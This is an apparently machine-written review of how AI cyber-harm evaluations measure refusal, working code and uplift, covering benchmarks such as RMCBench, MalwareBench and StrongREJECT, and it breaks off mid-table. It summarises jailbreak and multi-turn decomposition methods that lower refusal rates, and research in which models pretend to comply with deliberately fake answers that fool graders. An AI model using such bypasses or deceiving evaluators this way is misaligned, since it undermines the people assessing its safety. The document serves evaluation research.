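# Simulated and Live-Code Tests of Model Harmfulness: What Is Lost When the Generated Code Is Not Run

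## What willingness, working code and uplift each measure

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test language models to estimate how much the models would help an attacker, most often in cybersecurity. Many of these tests send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, known as a refusal corpus, and count how often it complies. Others run the code that the model writes, or let the model attack a practice network. A few compare the results of people who have access to the model with those of people who don't. All of these results are evidence about how dangerous a model is, but they measure different things and can support opposite conclusions about the same model.

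Suppose someone asks a model for a program that will lock a stranger's files and demand payment. The model agrees and writes two hundred lines, but the program crashes on line one because it tries to load a software library that doesn't exist. A test of willingness reasonably counts this as a safety failure, since the model should have refused. A live-code test, in which the tester runs the program in isolation, fairly records no working attack. Neither test measures uplift, which is whether the model's help left the person better able to carry out the attack. A competent programmer would fix the line in a minute. A novice might paste the error message back and get a corrected version, or might give up. Either of them could perhaps have found a similar working program elsewhere.

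### From request to harm

Several things have to go right for the attacker between the request and the damage.

| Step | Question | What a tester has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the model go along with the request? | The reply and, for an agent, its actions |
| Harmful content | Would the output do harm if it worked as written? | The output, as read by a person or by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) |
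| Parsing | Is the code valid in its programming language? | The verdict of a parser or compiler |
| Running | Does it build, start and finish without an error? | An actual run |
| Intended effect | Does it do what the attacker wanted? | The state of the target after the run |
| Defended target | Does it still work when someone is trying to stop it? | A run against a target with monitoring and people who respond |
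| Counterfactual | Could the attacker have done as well without the model? | Comparable attackers who lack the model |

Published tests stop at different rows. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes as far as running the code. It reports four rates for AI coding agents, each as a share of all prompts. When the agents started from an empty folder, they complied with 61% of prompts on average and produced harmful code that ran for 27%. "Ran" here means that the program finished with exit code 0, the number a program returns to the operating system when nothing has gone wrong. Exit code 0 doesn't show that an attack would work. A program can return 0 without achieving anything, and one that an attacker wants running in the background indefinitely would never finish.

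To check whether code has its intended effect, a tester has to decide before the run what change on the target would count, and then look for it. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) uses this method to test whether the code that models write for ordinary requests has security holes. Each piece of code goes into a fresh container (an isolated software environment), where it must build, start and pass functional tests. If it passes, the benchmark replays a known attack on the code and checks for an effect specified in advance, such as an action that the attacker had no permission to take. The same method can be used to test attack code, but the benchmark's scores don't carry over because they measure accidental flaws in harmless work. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, complain that writers on "code security" routinely conflate avoiding such flaws with refusing deliberate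 misuse.

Compliance is harder to judge when the model is an agent, meaning a model with software around it that lets it use tools. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) judged what agents said separately from what had happened on the machine, which they inspected after each conversation. Agents sometimes refused in words after the dangerous operation had gone through, and sometimes claimed success when nothing on the machine had changed. A tester who reads only the final message would misclassify both cases.

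Papers also use "attack success rate" in different senses. It usually means the share of requests whose output a judge labels harmful, as it does for Saha and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of cases with a confirmed change on the machine, so a 40% rate is a much stronger finding in their sense.

Few tests include a defended target. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks of real machines and software built to be attacked. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the ranges did not yet include active defenders, defensive tooling or any penalty for setting off alerts.

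### Multiplying the steps

Write $C$ for compliance, $H$ for harmful content, $S$ for valid syntax, $R$ for running, $E$ for the intended effect and $D$ for success against a defended target. The chance that one request yields a working attack is then

$$P(\text{working attack}) = P(C)\cdot P(H \mid C)\cdot P(S \mid C,H)\cdot P(R \mid C,H,S)\cdot P(E \mid C,H,S,R)\cdot P(D \mid C,H,S,R,E)$$

$P(H \mid C)$ is the chance that the output is harmful, given that the model complied. The product of the six factors follows from the chain rule of probability, which doesn't assume that the steps are independent. A refusal corpus gives an estimate of $P(C)$, and an LLM judge gives an estimate of $P(H \mid C)$. If all six factors were 0.8, the model would comply with 80% of requests and produce a working attack for about 26% of all requests.

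Whether a compliance rate is a good stand-in for the whole product therefore depends on the unmeasured factors. If they are all close to 1, the compliance rate is close to the product. If they are low but about the same for every model, the compliance rate still ranks the models correctly. If they differ between models, the ranking may be wrong.

There is some evidence that they do, from a domain where no code is involved. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology with a two-factor version of the formula:

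$$\text{expected harm} = (1 - RR)\times H_{\text{cond}}$$

where $RR$ is the share of harmful queries that produce no compliant answer and $H_{\text{cond}}$ is how severe the answers are, on a 100-point rubric, when the model does comply. Models that held out better under pressure did not give less actionable answers once they gave in. Models with comparable knowledge also differed markedly in how well they held out. So a reader who has only one of the numbers can't infer the others. As Jin and colleagues put it, knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them, while resistance alone understates it, because a model may refuse nearly everything and still give usable answers to the rest. Severity alone can't be read as risk, since it covers only the responses that the model chose to give. (The result is in rubric points per query, so it isn't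 a probability of real harm.)

Multiplying $P(C)$ from one benchmark by the running rate from another is unreliable, because each later factor depends on which requests got through the earlier ones. If a developer trains a model to refuse the requests that are easiest to turn into working programs, the remaining requests are harder, and the share of harmful code that runs will drop with no change in the model's programming skill.

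The formula also describes a single request, and attackers can ask again. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, twenty independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance is lower when the model lacks some piece of knowledge, because it will probably fail every time, and may be higher when the attacker feeds error messages back. A second attempt often fixes a failure like the program that crashed on its first line.

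### Uplift as a difference between two groups

The last row of the table is not one more factor in the product. Uplift compares two groups of attackers who are alike except that one has the model:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{with the model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{without it})$$

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. So its comparison group works without the model but has web search, documentation and the other resources people would normally use. A model could score highly on all six factors above and still provide almost no uplift if attackers can easily get an equivalent program without it. It could also provide a good deal of uplift without producing code that runs, for instance by explaining to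 a novice why an earlier attempt failed.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, rather than as a difference. The ratio is useful for comparing tasks that use different units, but the difference is the relevant quantity for estimating how much extra harm to expect. If a model raises success from 1% to 5% among novices and from 10% to 50% among skilled attackers, the ratio is 5 in both cases, but the model adds four successes per hundred novices and forty per hundred skilled attackers. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

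*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures uplift as a difference in overall risk. The developer estimates the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place, then subtracts the risk if nobody deploys the assistant. Refusals count in this calculation as delay, because safeguards lengthen the search for a way past them. The developer compares that delay with how much time novices would be willing to spend. On this account, a given refusal rate doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of uplift, since a 90% rate could mean a month of frustrated attempts or ten minutes of rephrasing.

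### Why developers measure all three

Willingness is what a model will do when someone asks. Capability is what it can do once refusals are removed, and uplift is what it adds to what attackers could already do. Developers need each for a different decision. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses capability evaluations to decide whether safeguards are necessary, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards) to decide whether they are sufficient. If a model can't do something dangerous, it matters much less whether it would agree to try.

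A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task, so developers measure capability on a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 on running a covert influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, and the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run such an operation autonomously. The helpful-only result is more reassuring because it would still hold if someone bypassed the refusals.

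The two measures can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Sol lets through nearly five times as many of the test requests as Astra, but an answer from Astra may help an attacker far more.

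A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a refusal corpus but be useless to people who defend networks. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

Uplift is the most expensive of the three to measure because it requires human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues note that such studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models keep being released. They add that red-teaming exercises tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show what anyone could have done with it. A poor result on a capability test doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

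### Three things called simulation

Researchers use the word "simulated" for three different arrangements. One is a text scenario, in which the tester describes a situation or makes a request, the model writes an answer, and a person or an LLM judge grades the answer without running any code it contains.

In a simulated environment, the model calls tools to take actions, but the results are invented. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes an environment that answers each tool call with a made-up reply in the correct format, after which the agent carries on as if the call had succeeded. No network traffic leaves the machine. For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 104 synthetic tools of this sort, small functions that imitate a web search or an email program and have no side effects. They acknowledge that this makes the tasks easier and less realistic, so the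 scores are proxies for harm and don't directly indicate a harmful ability.

A replica target, such as a cyber range, is "simulated" only in that nobody depends on it. The machines and software are real, the code runs, and the tester can inspect what it did. Text scenarios and invented tool results don't run the code, so even carefully designed ones can't provide evidence about whether it runs or has its intended effect.

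The word "sandbox" doesn't distinguish these cases either. Strictly, it means an isolated environment for running untrusted code, but *Delegated Misalignment* calls its layer of invented replies a "simulated sandbox". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, class 34 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks as sandboxed, including AgentHarm, which uses synthetic tools. Only five of the 40 use containers with real tools or live systems.

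Tests that don't run the generated code can make models look more dangerous than they are, because they give full marks to programs that crash. But the error may not always be in that direction. Li and colleagues report that benchmarks with more realistic environments show higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones on similar risks, although those benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not be the cause.

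### Why testers avoid running the code

Speed and cost are the obvious reasons to simulate tools instead of running them. The main AgentHarm evaluations took about ten minutes each, and a run cost $1 to $4 with GPT-4o at September 2024 prices. Li and colleagues report that a test in ToolEmu, where a language model invents the tool results, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. However, human reviewers confirmed that only 68.8% of the failures found with ToolEmu were real-world risks.

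Running the code also makes tests harder to repeat. A program that deletes a file or changes a setting alters the machine for the next test, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore the system for every test case. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) avoids this problem by simulating tool execution, citing safety and reproducibility.

Running the code can also be dangerous. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), which tests whether small models can write the code an intruder would use after breaking in, treats all generated code as untrusted and potentially destructive. Its pipeline starts with lightweight checks that don't require running the code, such as whether a function has the expected form, and sends only code that passes to a strictly isolated sandbox. Jin and colleagues prototyped a more elaborate setup for their tests of models with tools, with one sandbox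 for the model's commands, another for the targets, no internet access, and a kill switch for runaway behaviour. These safeguards take effort to build and maintain, and a mistake in the isolation can expose real systems to the code.

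## Tests that score only the model's written answer

Most public tests of whether a model will write malicious code score only its written answer. A researcher collects harmful requests, sends each one to the model, has a judge label the reply, and reports the share of replies with a particular label. Because nobody runs the code, these tests cover only the first two steps between request and harm, which are whether the model complies and whether its reply contains harmful content.

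### One test from start to finish

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of a benchmark that Meta later extended. One half tests for security flaws in the code that models write for ordinary requests. The other half measures "cyberattack helpfulness".

Security engineers wrote sentence fragments of three kinds: an opening, a context, and an attack technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. The team joined the fragments into full requests, and a language model reworded them for variety. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories of attacker behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families and collected three answers to each request.

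A pattern matcher then searched each answer for the wording of a refusal. If it found none, Llama-70b-chat described what the answer would mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b used the answer and that description to classify the answer as malicious or not. The final score is the share of all answers classified as malicious. It averaged 52% across models and categories (the paper's introduction gives 53%).

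The judge has to decide whether an answer would help with an attack that nobody attempts. Bhatt and colleagues count an answer as helpful if it addresses the request and contributes significantly to completing it, through code or guidance. They acknowledge that a model may agree to write complex, novel malware but produce something ineffective. They also note that they didn't check whether the pieces of offensive code would combine into a complete attack, and that the models had no chance to improve their code over several rounds.

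Models that specialise in code complied more often than general ones. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that these models can comply with more requests because they program better, and that they may also have had less safety training. The score can't separate the two explanations, because an answer counts as malicious only if it looks both willing and competent.

### RMCBench and MalwareBench

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) built *RMCBench*, a set of 473 prompts, purely to test whether models resist requests for malicious code. They started from 392 malware-related GitHub repositories. In 282 prompts, they describe a program in words and ask for the code ("text-to-code"). In the other 191, they supply existing malicious code and ask the model to fill in a missing part or translate it into another programming language ("code-to-code").

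ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and nine open models answered each prompt once. The open models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. On average, the eleven models refused 40.36% of the text-to-code prompts and 11.52% of the code-to-code prompts, or 28.71% overall. ChatGPT-4 refused 35.73% overall.

The models refused 60.80% of text-to-code prompts that contained an explicitly malicious keyword, but only 28.43% of those that described what the program should do without using one. Adding jailbreak templates (stock text meant to get past a model's safeguards) to the prompts without a keyword raised the average refusal rate to 36.18%. But ChatGPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from about 23% to 4%, and people had written most of the templates for that model. Llama-3-8B's rose from 28% to 69%, perhaps because its safety training had covered such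 templates.

The very low code-to-code figure shows that the models were clearly bad at refusing these requests, but it's much less clear that complying would have helped an attacker much. Chen and colleagues told their judge to count any completion as harmful, even if the added lines were innocuous by themselves, because they would complete a malicious program. The missing part averaged 3.8 lines. Someone who asks for a translation already has the whole program in another language.

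*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MalwareBench, a set of 3,520 prompts made by applying 11 jailbreak methods to each of 320 handwritten requests for malicious code. It tests 29 models, ranging in size from CodeGen-Multi (350 million parameters) to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) and including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The abstract gives an average refusal rate of 60.93% for the plain requests and 39.92% with the jailbreaks. But the main results table gives 49.65% with the jailbreaks, which agrees with the text's statement that about half of the attempts succeeded. The drop in refusals could therefore be about 21 points or about 11, depending on which figure is correct.

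None of these models is current. Saha and colleagues later gave coding agents RMCBench's 182 text-to-code prompts without jailbreak templates, and the agents complied with 61% when they started from an empty folder. Based on the rates above, the 2024 models failed to refuse about 57% of the same prompts. The similar numbers don't establish a lack of progress, because the models, the software around them and the judging had all changed. Comparing OpenAI's 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra with ChatGPT-4's 35.73% wouldn't measure progress either, because OpenAI's figure comes from its own evaluations.

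### How much depends on the judge

For MalwareBench, three different models judged the same answers to the jailbroken prompts. They arrived at these refusal rates:

| Model under test | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 29 models | 45.05% | 63.20% | 40.68% |
| o1-preview | 76.08% | 79.20% | 76.59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.30% | 68.72% | 56.73% |
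| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.00% | 50.09% | 25.54% |
| CodeGen-Multi (350M) | 42.95% | 81.19% | 39.57% |

Changing the judge moves the average by more than 22 points, which is more than the effect the abstract attributes to the jailbreaks. It also changes the ranking, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses more than CodeGen-Multi when GPT-4o is the judge but less when GPT-4o-mini is. CodeGen-Multi often produces irrelevant text, so the judges probably disagree about whether an answer that makes no sense is a refusal.

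Li and colleagues compared three model judges with three experts on 300 answers. The experts marked whether the tested model had refused and, if it hadn't, scored the answer's quality from 1 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 4 (detailed, with well-developed code that fulfils the request). GPT-4o matched the experts exactly on 67.67% of answers, GPT-4o-mini on 53.00% and Llama 3.3 on 40.33%. GPT-4o's agreement rises to 80.33% if a quality score only has to fall in the same half of the scale.

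On the simpler matter of whether the model had refused at all, GPT-4o seems to have agreed with the experts on about 90% of answers, Llama 3.3 on 87% and GPT-4o-mini on 74%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes went in one direction: it missed compliance in 24.67% of answers and wrongly reported it in 1.33%. (The published rates add up only if these are shares of all 300 answers.) A rough correction is

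$$\text{corrected refusal rate} = \text{reported rate} - \text{missed compliance} + \text{falsely reported compliance}$$

For GPT-4o-mini this gives 63.20 − 24.67 + 1.33, or about 40%. The same correction gives 41% for GPT-4o and 48% for Llama 3.3. The corrected rates for the three judges are much closer together, assuming that the 300 answers are typical of the rest. A few hundred hand labels can remove much of the error in a refusal rate, which could otherwise be off by 20 points.

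Chen and colleagues checked ChatGPT-4's labels on 269 RMCBench answers. It recognised all 60 refusals and 168 of the 171 harmful answers. But it marked 27 of the 38 unclear answers as harmful, including fragments of malicious code that the human reviewers found meaningless and hard to read. The reported weighted accuracy is 96.2%, while the unweighted share of correct labels is 88%. The mistakes hardly affect the refusal rate, because few of them involve the refusal label. They would affect a harmful-answer rate from the same judge more, since about one in seven of its "harmful" labels in the sample went to an unclear answer.

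Bhatt and colleagues inspected 465 answers and found that the judge had 94% precision (the share of flagged answers that were helpful to an attacker) and 84% recall (the share of helpful answers that the judge flagged). These figures imply that the judge undercounted helpful answers, and that the true share was about 58% (0.52 × 0.94 / 0.84) rather than the 52% it flagged.

All of these checks compare one reading of an answer with another. An expert who scores an answer 4 thinks the code looks complete and correct, and a judge that agrees is a good substitute for that expert, but neither has checked whether the program starts. Even perfect agreement with human readers would be weak evidence that the code runs or does what it was meant to do.

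### Why refusal rates from different corpora don't compare

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen corpora of malicious-code requests from 2023 to 2025, ending their search in May 2026. Besides the three above, the review includes AdvBench, JailbreakBench, CySecBench, MOCHA, Scam2Prompt, RedCode and JAWS-Bench, among others. RedCode and JAWS-Bench also run code. The corpora range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Young and Moody chose not to average the refusal rates because they thought nobody could interpret the result.

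Corpora of malicious-code requests can be sorted by the form of the input, by whether the exchange takes one turn or several, and by how openly the request states its purpose. Most of the possible combinations have one corpus or none, while single-turn requests for code have many. The percentage of "malicious-code requests" that a model is reported to refuse therefore depends heavily on which kinds of corpus people have published. A model that refuses 80% of MalwareBench and 80% of CySecBench has the same score on two different tests, since MalwareBench consists of hand-written requests with jailbreaks applied and CySecBench consists of requests that language models generated from a list of attack terms.

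Refusal rates can differ greatly between tests. In 2023, safety-trained models refused nearly all of AdvBench's plain requests. A year later, the average refusal rate on RMCBench was 28.71%, and models are unlikely to have become that much worse in between.

None of the thirteen corpora, Young and Moody found, comes with a Fleiss-type agreement statistic for its refusal labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

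$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the average share of pairs of raters who give an item the same label. $P_e$ is what that share would be if the raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Without such a statistic, a reader can't tell whether a five-point difference between two models is larger than the disagreement among the raters.

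Young and Moody also go too far in claiming that no corpus has a human baseline for calibrating its LLM judge. RMCBench, MalwareBench and CyberSecEval all have the hand checks described above, and the review mentions MalwareBench's 300 expert labels and JailbreakBench's set of 300 human preferences. But there is no published measure of how far independent human raters agree on the refusal labels. People may well disagree about the hard cases too, in which case a judge's "errors" depend partly on who did the checking. Young and Moody cite a correlation of only 0.59 between GPT-4's and people's ratings of how safe conversations are.

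### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Refusal rates from different corpora are hard to compare partly because a corpus may mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. It may include both a request for a working keylogger (a program that records what someone types) and a request to explain how keyloggers work, and a model may treat the two differently. Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* that a single refusal rate over such a mixture does not show which kind of request the model refuses.

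One study combined 6,675 prompts from eight corpora and had five language models from different companies label each one as a request for code or for knowledge. A label needed three of the five votes. The models labeled 4,748 prompts as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, while four remained ambiguous. All of the RMCBench and MalwareBench prompts in the bank are requests for code, whereas AdvBench has 123 requests for code and 393 for knowledge. If models refuse requests for knowledge more readily than requests for code, this may partly explain why the refusal rate is nearly total on AdvBench but low on RMCBench.

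The review offers some evidence that they do. It mentions a comparison of thirteen coding models in which the gap between the two kinds of request ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The sentence reporting this is muddled, but from the surrounding argument, the models seem to have almost always refused requests for knowledge and refused requests for code less often. The comparison is Young and Moody's own unpublished work, so outsiders can't check the prompts, the models or the judging. It is plausible that models refuse requests for code less often, but the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

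The labels in the bank are better supported. Fleiss' kappa across the five judges was 0.767, and at least four of them agreed on 95.0% of prompts. Young and Moody had earlier labelled 3,133 of the prompts with five other judges, and the two panels reached the same result on 94.45% of these. On the 3,031 prompts where both panels chose a definite label, Cohen's kappa (a similar statistic for two raters) was 0.952.

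Young and Moody conclude that the distinction is real and not an artefact of particular judges. The second panel makes it unlikely that one odd judge produced the labels. But both panels consisted of language models given the same instructions and the same eight worked examples, so they could share mistakes that a human rater would catch. The figures also concern only what a request asks for. They don't measure how well judges recognise a refusal, or whether code that a model writes in reply would work.

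Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. On the MalwareBench prompts, the average agreement between judges was 0.989, yet kappa was −0.006. Almost every label was "code", so random labelling in the same proportions would also have produced agreement of about 0.989, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. Young and Moody therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa. The same problem could arise for refusal labels on a model that refuses nearly everything.

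### Errors in both directions

These tests show whether a model's safeguards trigger on a given set of requests, provided the judge has been well checked. The resulting rate is problematic as a measure of danger.

One error in these tests is to count useless answers as harmful. MalwareBench treats any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even an irrelevant one. Averaged over the three judges, CodeGen-Multi failed to refuse 45% of the jailbroken prompts and o1-preview 23%, so CodeGen-Multi appears to be twice as dangerous. But MalwareBench also has the quality scale, which is modelled on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for how useful a jailbroken model's answers are. With refusals scored as 0, CodeGen-Multi averages 0.57 and o1-preview 0.82. Dividing by the share of answers that weren't refusals gives about 1.3 for CodeGen-Multi, close to the score for irrelevant text, and about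 3.6 for o1-preview. The quality scores reverse the ranking without requiring anyone to run the code.

The opposite error is to miss harm from requests that look innocent. The MOCHA corpus includes conversations that split a malicious goal into harmless-looking pieces. Young and Moody report that refusal rates on these conversations fell by as much as 54.1 points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. A corpus of single, openly malicious requests would not have revealed this drop. A judge that sees only one piece of the conversation might also correctly label that piece harmless.

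Scam2Prompt tests for a harm that a refusal rate can't measure. Its 1,559 prompts are ordinary-looking developer requests that never mention a malicious purpose, but models often answer them with code that contains the address of a scam website. The rate of malicious code ranged from 12.7% to 43.8% across the models tested. Refusal would be the wrong response, because the developer has asked for something legitimate. Scam2Prompt detects the malicious code by checking the addresses against services that track malicious sites.

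### The case for measuring refusal itself

Developers still have good reasons to use these tests. Bhatt and colleagues point out that code isn't inherently malicious or benign. A script that encrypts a home directory could protect its owner's privacy or form part of a ransomware attack. Running the script would show that it encrypts files in either case, so evaluators have to look at the request to judge whether the model should have written it. If someone openly asks for help with a crime, the model should decline whether or not its code would have worked.

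Developers can also change a model's refusal behavior directly, and a test that breaks down the results by type of attack shows them where to improve the safeguards. A bug in the generated code is poor protection, since the next version of the model may not make the same mistake. If a developer dismissed a failed refusal because the program crashed, a more capable model would probably have the same gap in its safeguards.

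This is a sound argument for testing refusal in its own right, but it doesn't support using the refusal rate to estimate how many attacks would succeed. Refusal is only desirable when the request is harmful, so a test must also check whether the model refuses harmless requests. The second version of CyberSecEval added a false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model turns down because they resemble malicious ones. JailbreakBench similarly pairs its 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign counterparts.

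## Whether a model that stops refusing still gives useful answers

A model that stops refusing may still give useless answers, as CodeGen-Multi often did on MalwareBench. A more capable model might also give worse answers than usual after someone bypasses its safeguards. If those answers are much worse, a high compliance rate overstates the danger.

### Compliant answers that help nobody

Many early papers on bypassing safeguards claimed success rates close to 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) suspected that the graders were too generous. They tried to reproduce a lower claimed rate, 43% against GPT-4, and found that the answers were generally empty or incoherent.

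Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, including non-violent crime and disinformation. Someone with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so it's fairly easy to tell good answers from bad ones. An LLM judge marks whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

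where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing gets 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the graders, five people rated 1,361 answers from four models, covering 17 bypass methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal wording overrated the answers by 0.484 on average. Four earlier graders that prompt a language model overrated them by between 0.15 and 0.35, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal search's ranking of the bypass methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it ranked higher tended to be less useful.

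Souly and colleagues thought the bypass methods made models less capable as well as more willing to answer. To test this, they applied 37 methods to forbidden prompts sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. Refusals couldn't explain a bad answer in either experiment. The methods that were best at stopping safety-trained models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers in both.

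Most of the 37 methods scored poorly on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, but an attacker who chose the best method for each prompt would get average scores of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96 on the three models.

### Convincing answers can be wrong

StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or implausible answers, but a specific and convincing answer may still be wrong. Some graders ignore errors by design. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) includes instructions for a judge to count a clear attempt as a success, noting that "it is OK if generated code has errors".

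*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. According to the paper's own manual analysis, widely used graders based on GPT-4 overstate success by 27% on average. The experiments used Llama-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are old or small models that are especially likely to try to answer and fail.

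More capable models may also give wrong answers deliberately. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) let more than 80 models choose whether to refuse each harmful request, comply, or pretend to comply with an answer that only looks harmful. Many models often chose to pretend, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The choice was somewhat artificial because the prompt listed the options with examples of each. When told to fake an answer, the more capable models did so more convincingly, and the fakes fooled the graders that read only the text, including StrongREJECT.

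*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) collected 154 answers in which models deliberately pretended to comply. StrongREJECT, with Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, marked 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, yet the same grader matched human labels on 92.0% of a separate set of 262 answers. Nobody checked all 154 answers for errors, so a few may have been accurate.

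Wu and colleagues propose an alternative grader that splits an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It doesn't run any code either. It marked 42.2% of the 154 answers as successful with one model as judge and 18.2% with another, so the result still depends heavily on the judge. They also applied it to multi-step answers that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22% and 51% of these answers in three datasets and none in the fourth. The samples were small (49 to 77 answers each), and a rejection shows only that the new grader disagrees with the old label.

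### The jailbreak tax

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with known answers, so no judge has to decide whether the model got them right. It uses them because answers to harmful requests are hard to evaluate. It takes expertise to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and unless researchers have a version of the model that doesn't refuse, they can't know how good its answers would have been without the jailbreak.

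So they took ordinary questions and made models refuse them. Most of the questions were multiple-choice biology or school mathematics. For some tests, the researchers instructed or trained the model to refuse the whole subject. For others, they reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which set off the model's existing safeguards but left the answer unchanged. They then bypassed the refusals and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of normal accuracy that the model loses:

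$$T = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{bypass}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the share of questions the model gets right when nothing makes it refuse. $A_{\text{bypass}}$ is the share it gets right after the bypass, counting only the questions it doesn't refuse. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the drop is 20 percentage points and the tax is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%.

Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from how often the bypass works. With $C$ for the compliance rate after the bypass,

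$$\text{correct answers as a share of all requests} = C\times A_{\text{base}}\times(1 - T)$$

If the model in the example still refused half of the questions, the tax would remain 25%, but the person asking would get correct answers to only 30% of all the questions (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75).

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight bypass methods on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The jailbreak tax, which is the relative drop in accuracy after a bypass, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 26%, even though some methods got an answer more than 99% of the time. In one example, a bypassed model explained its reasoning in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A grader that rewards detail could easily have given that answer a high score.

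How often a method got past the refusals was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, so the training or instruction to refuse can't have caused the losses. The loss was not consistently larger on harder mathematics problems, and it was not smaller in larger models. For most methods, it was similarly high on Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

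### Smaller losses in more capable models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 bypass methods on five Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They also ran Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering. All five benchmarks used harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The table compares the weakest and strongest configurations, with accuracy after the bypass averaged over the 28 methods.

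| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal → bypassed | Accuracy lost | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal → bypassed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
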